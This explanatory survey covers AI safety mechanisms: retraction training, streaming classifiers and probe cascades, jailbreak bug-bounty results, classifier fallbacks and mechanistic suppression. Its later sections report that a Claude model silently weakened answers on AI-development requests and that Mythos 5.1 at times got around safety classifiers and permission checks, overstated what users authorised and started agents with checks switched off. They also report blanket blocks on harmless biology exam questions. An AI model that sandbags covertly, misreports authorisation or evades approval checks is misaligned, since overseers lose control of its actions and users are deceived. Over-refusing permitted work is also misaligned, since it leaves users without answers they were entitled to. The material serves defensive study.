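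Later fine-tuning can stop a model from retracting what it has written. Sel and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples in two ways. The first protected only the model's first few tokens, while the second protected its behaviour wherever the original model gave its backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%. On a public set of harmful requests, an attack that supplied the start of the reply then succeeded 80.3% of the time against the first version and 7.7% against the second.

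### Rewarding useful retractions

BSAFE has to write out a harmful passage again to remove it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, replaced this with a shorter command. The model emits one token naming the type of violation and another meaning "backtrack by X tokens". Software deletes that many tokens from the output, and the model carries on. This used an average of 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

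The researchers also changed the training data. A model trained on BSAFE's examples had won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary chatbot model, because the generated answers in those examples were generic and often poor. For the new data, the researchers took good answers written by the model being trained and inserted a harmful passage into each, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue. A model trained this way won 49.4% of comparisons. The paper's formula for the training input leaves out the inserted passage, presumably by mistake, since the model would then have nothing to delete.

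After fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples, the model wrote its own replies and a second language model, the critic, judged them. The reward depended on both the need for a retraction and its result:

| Model's action | Critic's finding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | The reply is safe | +1 |
| No retraction | The reply contains a violation | −1 |
| Retraction | The deleted passage was harmless | −0.5 |
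| Retraction | The deleted passage was a violation, and the new text is safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
| Retraction | The deleted passage was a violation, but the new text is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, these rewards penalize every needless retraction. They also imply a threshold for retracting. Suppose a passage has probability q of being a violation, the rest of the reply is safe, and any correction would succeed. Retracting then earns an average reward of q − 0.5(1 − q), and leaving the passage earns (1 − q) − q, so retracting earns more when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the correction would always fail, the threshold rises to about 65%.

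A successful correction earns the same +1 as a reply that needed none. Training therefore does little to discourage violations that the model can reliably fix, although a correction that might fail is riskier than a clean reply. Deliberate mistakes were a greater concern with SCoRe, which gave a bonus for corrections.

Sel and colleagues tested the critic on 100 replies and found it 97.6% to 98.0% accurate. They classify 43 violations as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, 100 in total, so every reply seems to have contained a violation. If so, the test measured missed violations but not false alarms. Training with a weaker critic, 82% accurate on the same replies, still worked well. Plain harmful requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% with the stronger critic.

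The full results compare five methods. The first two columns of figures give ranges over five models with 1 to 9 billion weights, and lower is better:

| Method | Harmful requests | Harmful text planted partway through the reply | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot training | 24–28% | 68–81% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22–25% | 61–72% | 62.6% |
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful activations | 17–21% | 13–18% | 10.7% |
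| Fine-tuning on retractions | 14–17% | 3–6% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with retraction | 1–2% | 3–7% | 4.7% |

Fine-tuning was enough when the harmful text came from someone else, but reinforcement learning made the biggest difference when the models wrote the whole reply themselves. Results for the reset token were similar, with imitation working much better on unsafe openings supplied by an attacker than on those the model wrote itself. This fits SCoRe's approach of training a model on its own mistakes.

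Sel and colleagues also blocked the retraction tokens in a trained model. Harmful requests then succeeded 18% of the time, up from 1%, compared with 24% for the ordinary chatbot. Most of the gain came from retractions, and about 6 points came from safer first attempts. When retractions were blocked only in the middle of a reply, the rate was 7%. The split may differ for other methods. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, includes an example in which the trained model never begins the unsafe reasoning.

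The trained models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics were within 0.3 points of the ordinary chatbots' scores. This suggests that retractions seldom spoiled correct work, but Sel and colleagues don't report how often the trained models retracted harmless text. They also don't compare their method with the original reset token.

### Taking back wrong facts

Unsafe text is often easy to recognise once written, but a false statement can look just like a true one. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models retract false answers in ordinary words, without using a special token or being asked to check. For example, they asked for a politician born in New York City, started the reply with "Hillary Clinton", and let the model continue. They used only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked separately, for example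 by correctly stating where Clinton was born.

Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 26% of its wrong answers to questions like this one, and two other models withdrew 11% and 13%. When the questions asked for the child of a named parent, the three rates were 15%, 3% and 2%. The models had the information needed to spot these errors but seldom used it.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. On the new answers, the probes were better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. Pushing the activations towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. Pushing them towards "true" almost eliminated retractions. So a model that has learned the correct fact can still fail to retract a wrong answer, because its activations represent that answer as true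 while it is writing.

Fine-tuning raised the share of wrong answers that Llama withdrew to 85% on the first set of questions and 90% on the second. But only 78% of the answers it withdrew on the first set, and 90% on the second, were wrong. About half of the test answers were wrong, which implies that the share of right answers withdrawn rose from about 3% to 24% on the first set and from 4% to 10% on the second. At the first set's rates, if 80 out of 100 first answers were right, the model would withdraw about 19 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The test questions were also like those used in training.

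### What a retraction cannot undo

Users can still remember text after it is deleted from the screen. The 2026 method can hide a retraction by holding the latest tokens in a small buffer before displaying them, but only if the buffer is at least as long as the deleted passage. At 50 tokens per second, a 100-token buffer would delay the text by two seconds and still fail to hide a retraction of more than 100 tokens. To hide a retraction made with a reset token, the software would have to hold back the whole reply, because the model might reset at any point. That wait could be much longer than the one-second average delay that Zhang and colleagues measured.

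Some methods leave the earlier text in place. *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, detects risk as the reply develops and steers the model towards a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The paper calls this "causal but not retroactive", since the detector can affect only later tokens.

Neither the reset token nor the "backtrack by X tokens" command removes the deleted text from the model's context, the text from which it computes each new token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe text can help the model write a safer reply, presumably because it shows what to avoid. Research on other tasks gives reason to doubt this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts tended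 to repeat the structure of the old mistakes, and telling the model that the earlier attempt was wrong did not fully solve the problem.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect over long tasks. When the researchers added errors to the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors in later turns. Larger models were no less affected. Neither study used reset tokens, which mark the earlier text as rejected, so the effect may be smaller in models trained to retract text.

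If the software deletes both the bad passage and the reset token from the context, the model is back where it was before it wrote the passage. A model that always picks its most likely token would then write it again. To prevent this, the software would have to leave some warning in the context or change how the model picks its next tokens.

Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system for these models that checks the first block of text with a small classifier. If the block seems unsafe, the system masks it again, along with part of the user's prompt, and has the model fill in the gaps. Masking part of the prompt changes the input that led to the unsafe text, so the model is less likely to repeat it.

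Retraction is weakest when an agent has already acted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which it can only sometimes reverse. For example, deleting the record of a payment doesn't return the money. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes a similar point about leaked information, since restoring a file on the agent's computer doesn't retrieve copies other people have received.

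Erasing the record may even make matters worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) discusses an experiment in which deleting a failed step and restarting from a clean context did not raise the agent's success rate. The agent was most likely to repeat the failed action under this treatment, much as a model might write a deleted passage again.

Undoing an action usually requires preparation. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, each tool saves what it will need to reverse an action before carrying it out. Before deleting a database, for instance, it copies the contents. Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed, so any veto has to come before the agent acts. The system holds back such actions until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to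 roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent's own records.

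## Classifiers that stop a reply while it is being written

Retraction relies on the model that wrote the bad text to detect it. A streaming classifier is a separate check that scores a reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the details of one such system. In 2026 it used the same design to guard Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model.

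### From written rules to a threshold

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. Each classifier starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. A constitution covering chemical weapons might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent but allow an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body.

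Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor from the same company. Building a classifier of this kind takes four steps:

1. Developers write the rules.
2. Language models generate example conversations, each with a label of harmless or harmful under those rules.
3. Developers fine-tune a language model on the examples to predict the label.
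4. They choose a threshold by running the classifier on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues usually picked the one at which it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The classifier scores the request before the model replies, then scores the exchange again after each new batch of tokens. The reply stops as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. A harmless reply therefore has to stay below the threshold at every check, and longer replies go through more checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would cut off 4.9% of harmless replies that needed 50 checks. Scores within one reply are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with length.

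When Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on stored attacks, they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even late in the reply. They note that this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

### Judging the reply together with the request

The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the reply, and the reply classifier did not receive the request. "Heat it gently, then add the other liquid a drop at a time" could come from a recipe for hollandaise sauce or from instructions for making a poison, and only the request shows which. The request alone doesn't reliably show whether the reply is harmful either, because the reply to a question about a poison may be first-aid advice or a refusal.

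An exchange classifier evaluates the reply in the context of the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing request classifier could do this without special training. Using it this way cost 50% more than running the earlier pair of classifiers, because a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, now read every reply. An even smaller model had done this before.

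To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method produced answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

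Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. Four methods got past the earlier design on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one method got past the exchange classifier on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Two vulnerabilities are too few to establish the size of the improvement. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about four in that many queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The new classifier had the request as context and was also a larger model than the earlier reply classifier, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the benefit came from the context. The two designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that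 this matters much less than the quality of the classifier.

### A cheap screen before the full check

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues turned the exchange classifier into a cascade. A screening classifier, which is about a third of the size of the full one and uses about a third of the compute, checks every exchange. When it flags one, the full classifier decides whether to stop the reply. Because a false alarm from the screener leads only to a second check, the researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal tests. It sent about 10% of traffic to the full classifier.

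If the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

screener + share passed on × full classifier = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The screener accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. It uses most of the compute because it runs on everything. Halving the share passed on would lower the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the screener's compute would lower it to 0.27.

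The cascade also used a newer full classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software. The newer classifier alone used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier. Adding the cascade should have cut compute by a factor of about 7 (3 ÷ 0.43), but Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of 5.4. Their inputs are approximate, and running two classifiers may add overhead.

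A cascade can miss a harmful exchange at either stage. If the screener sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the full classifier, which catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. Testing showed little sign of lost protection. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. None of the five worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the paid programme found methods that did, with substantial effort.

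OpenAI described a related design in its 2025 system cards (safety reports) for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, its screener is a fast classifier that determines whether content is about biology and sends only that content to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic's screener looks for attempts to obtain harmful content instead. Identifying a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second check. The compute required therefore depends on how much biology users ask about. If biology were 3% of traffic and the filter used 1% as much compute as the full check, the total would be 4% of the compute needed to run the full check on everything, but on a service for biologists it could approach 100%.

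### A probe as the screener

Since the screener used most of the compute, Cunningham and colleagues looked for one that needed less. They used a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of activations that the protected model computes anyway. Higher scores mean harm is more likely. They estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-weight language model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

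A score based on one token is noisy, so the researchers averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the probe without averaging would put the chance of harm at the high-scoring token above 99.9%. The average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 88%. Averaging therefore makes the probe respond to sustained evidence rather than to a single odd word. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

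The training labels caused another problem. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Take two replies that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one reply and harmless in the other, and would push the probe's estimate there towards 50%. The researchers instead gave each position in the reply a weight that rises with its averaged score, s:

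weight = exp(s/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s/τ) over all positions

The loss multiplies the prediction error at each position by its weight and sums the results. A small τ concentrates training on the highest scores, and a large one spreads it evenly. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 3, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. When the label is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, because the high score is correct and scoring the opening as harmless adds little to the loss. When the label is harmless, the same scores give a loss of 3.0, almost all of it from the false alarm. This large penalty suits streaming, where one false alarm ends the reply.

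The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. The probe did better than the small screening classifier and almost as well as the full classifier, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting or reading fewer layers made it worse.

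Combining the probe's score with the full classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text-reading classifiers. On the testers' exchanges, the probe agreed less with the full classifier than the two text-reading classifiers agreed with each other, so its mistakes overlapped less with the full classifier's. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same data they tested it on, which slightly favours the combination, but weighting the two scores equally did almost as well.

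In the final system, the probe monitors every reply and sends suspicious exchanges to a full classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25, and with a threshold of 0 the reply continues. If the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the reply stops. The full classifier can therefore overrule the probe only if it is confident enough. The probe reads the activations of one particular model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each new model needs a new probe.

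### Cost, refusals and vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 one:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
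| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the rebuilt 2025 design. Most of the last reduction follows from the cascade formula. The probe uses almost no compute and sent 5.5% of real traffic to the next stage, so the total is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is about an eightfold reduction, as the researchers report. Sharma and colleagues' system had added 23% to the compute needed to run the protected model. If the rebuilt version added the same amount, the final system would add about 0.8%.

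The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop and did not work on all eight questions. At the rate for the 2025 design, they would have found between three and four on average, and by chance would have found one or none about 12% of the time. But the newer designs may have faced a harder test, because for the last two systems Anthropic had raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the questions and given testers practice material.

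The refusal rate was 0.38% in the 2025 report and 0.05% for the final system, but the new techniques account for little of that fall. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The four systems also guarded different models at different times, so small differences between them may come from differences in traffic. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real requests in the background. It includes both correct and false vetoes, so the false veto rate was at most one request in 2,000.

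That result depended heavily on the full classifier. Of every 110 exchanges that the probe passed to it, the combined score led to a refusal in only one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat even an accurate classifier, so developers have to test the whole system, not just its parts.

### Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic extended this design to much broader subjects in June 2026. It released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities (distillation), and work on building the most advanced language models.

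The cybersecurity filter has the same structure as the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model, and the system combines their verdicts. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges about cyberattacks, then added variations that mimicked jailbreaks and attacks its automated testers generated. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by agents, which it considers the main route to large-scale abuse.

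In one company test, the model tried to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns (steps in the agent's work) out of a possible 300. They missed few attempts in this test, where the purpose of the task was plain. The test didn't measure false vetoes, and an agent may do useful work for an attacker before it is flagged.

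When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on this fallback.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how fallback works when a classifier flags a reply partway through. The software keeps the text that the user has already received, a marker shows where Fable 5 stopped, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. A reset token would instead discard that text. If Fable 5 was writing a command for a tool, developers have to discard the unfinished command because the software can't read it.

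Sending the same request again usually triggers the same block, because the text that caused it is still in the conversation. The apps therefore stay on the replacement model after a switch, although the user can go back. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* adds that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so an attached document can cause a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

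At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. By September, according to Anthropic, it was charging for such blocks by the biology, distillation and language-model-development classifiers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on them. Anthropic says these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates. If the biology classifier blocks a harmless question, the user may pay for both the blocked request and the replacement model's answer.

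The same design now protects other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* describes tiered fallbacks, in which some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5 and some cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. These models block distillation attempts without a fallback. Anthropic also considers signals about how far it can trust an account.

### A deliberate margin of false vetoes

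Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to flag some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and says Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier launch. With the margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic accepted that users would find this frustrating so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

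Simple arithmetic shows why a developer might do this. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. A veto is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected loss to an innocent user, which happens when

p > cost of a false veto ÷ (cost of a false veto + cost of a missed veto)

If a missed veto is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is about 0.1%, and nearly all the requests just above it are harmless. A fallback lowers the threshold further, because the user still gets an answer from a good model. If that made a false veto only a fifth as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.02%. The calculation assumes that the classifier can estimate such small probabilities accurately, which is hard to establish.

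Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions would be unaffected, The Decoder reported, which means fewer than one in 20 would be affected. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, since a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 unrelated requests and each had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions would be affected. For 5% of sessions to be affected, the chance per request would have to be about 0.26%.

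The burden fell mostly on particular subjects. *Redeploying Fable 5* concerns cybersecurity, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows what this meant in practice. It put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8:

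| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Each block in this test produced an error message, and the replacement model gave no answer. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so little can be inferred from it about ordinary use. The test's anonymous author concluded that the classifier couldn't tell school biology from research biology. But Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so the result may reflect the rules more than the classifier's ability to apply them.

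Users complained that these blocks were too broad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) cites Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

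A different restriction drew a stronger reaction, although Anthropic estimated that it would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could deliberately weaken its answers when users asked for help developing advanced language models, without telling them. Users had no way to detect this override. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the outcry and Anthropic's apology. The company replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 within days of the launch.

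The margin also grew in one respect after launch. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic says that less capable models could do everything described in the researchers' report. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also caused more false vetoes during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

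### Narrowing the rules

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. It first rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and generated new training data from the new rules. After this, users could ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

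Anthropic reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier missed nothing harmful, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on content that the new rules allow. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and research-level content, but it doesn't report how often the classifier missed such content, so readers can't tell from the 85% whether it became more accurate or just more permissive.

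Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, the company described it as a reduction in all biology fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of an updated model, described it as a reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second measure leaves out the research questions that the classifier still blocks, so the two would normally give different results.

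Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The drop comes partly from better classification and partly from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may now look for weaknesses in software, though not build attacks that exploit them, so some requests that were once correctly blocked are now allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company kept a wide safety margin because of the model's greater abilities, and that the model's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

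Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the remaining interventions reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks on which the safeguards had intervened, so the fallback recovered some of the lost score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, such tasks scored zero. Benchmarks may contain far more security work than most people's requests, and some of the five-point gap could be chance.

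### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act, because some actions can't be undone. A classifier can take that person's place. The agent then runs a command or deletes a file only if the classifier approves, and otherwise has to find another way or stop.

An agent continues to work on its task after a veto, unlike a chatbot whose reply a classifier has cut off, so it may look for a way around the veto. Anthropic acknowledges that its latest model can sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers that replace them when the agent runs automatically. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The company says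 the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own.

A classifier can be misled by this kind of overstatement if it relies on the agent's description of what the user wants. Reading the user's own messages gives it independent evidence, much as seeing the request helps an exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, all these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Most of those completions probably involved no veto, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent tries to get around a veto when it meets one.

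## Suppression inside the network and at the choice of words

A classifier that monitors a reply can act only after the model has produced some text. A veto can also act earlier, inside the network or when the model picks its next token, so that the unwanted words never appear. Developers can add such a veto, but models also learn to suppress words during ordinary training. One of the most closely studied examples involves a sentence about two people at a shop.

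### How a model avoids repeating a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", because John is the one giving the drink. Both names are in the text, so the model has to choose one and suppress the other.

Attention heads do most of this work. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the position the model is working on. It divides its attention among those tokens and passes on information mainly from the ones that get the most. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the process in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. They swapped a head's output for its output on a different sentence and measured how far the gap between the two names' logits changed. The heads that mattered work in sequence:

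1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to produce a signal against John.
3. Mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because of the inhibition signal, they attend less to John and more to Mary.

Another head, called a negative mover, attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit directly. With these heads working together, the model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences.

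The inhibition signal seems to identify a position in the sentence, not a name. In *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), the same researchers studied the smaller GPT-2 on 200 sentences, half of which began with the right name and half with the repeated one. By scaling one component of one inhibition head's output, they could make a mover head avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which was correct.

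Inhibition heads can also suppress the wrong thing. In another task, GPT-2 Medium was given a text describing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and had to give the pencil's colour. It always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to work as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model already had the means to suppress a word but lacked a good signal for which one. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it isn't a general repair.

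### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through training. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages, and measured

logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name

In the version with 160 million weights, the average difference was −0.753 after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which made the model about twice as likely to write "John" as "Mary". By the end of training, the average was +3.790, which made "Mary" about 44 times as likely as "John".

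When Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names, the early model favoured the right one in 31.7% of sentences, which is worse than chance. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below 50%. Meanwhile, the model was getting steadily better at predicting ordinary text, so its overall score did not reveal the problem.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the early errors to heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. When the researchers changed the name the heads received from the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that they were copying.

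The head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model barely did so at this stage. It gave 0.9% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later it gave 84.9%, and by the end 93.4%. Its direct effect on that name's logit at these three points was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22.

To test whether this head could account for the recovery, the researchers copied its weights from the finished model into the early one and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same change closed 68% of the gap in a model with 410 million weights and 41% in one with a billion. Suppression by a single head therefore accounts for much of the improvement, though other parts of the network contribute.

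Why copying develops first is still unclear. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or that the order may depend on the training data. They found similar reversals in other models, but worked out the details only for these three small ones.

Suppression of this kind also applies to words other than names. *Copy Suppression* (Callum McDougall and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict that word and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, a tendency to copy recent words would favour "love" again, and the head counteracts it. The head therefore acts as a small veto on a word favoured by an earlier part of the network.

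### A refusal that is on by default

Larger models can also suppress a refusal. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. The paper looks for features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a name the model recognises, other features inhibit this group and the model answers.

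The model answered "basketball" when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it replied that it didn't know. They then artificially activated the features for a known answer, which removed the default refusal that had been preventing a guess, and the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The same arrangement can fail without any outside interference. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it, so recognition is an imperfect guide to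 whether the model can answer.

### Circuit breakers

Developers can also train suppression into a network deliberately. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced one method, the circuit breaker, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It is extra training that disrupts the activations a model would need to continue a harmful reply.

The training uses two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary, and compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original. In simplified form, the loss is

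loss = a × max(0, cosine between new and original activations on harmful text) + b × distance between new and original activations on ordinary text

The cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of training, the new and original activations are the same, so the part of the loss for harmful text is at its highest. Training turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they reach a right angle, after which turning them further does not lower the loss. The second part of the loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was. The weights a and b change during training to put more emphasis on disruption at first and more on preserving ordinary behaviour later.

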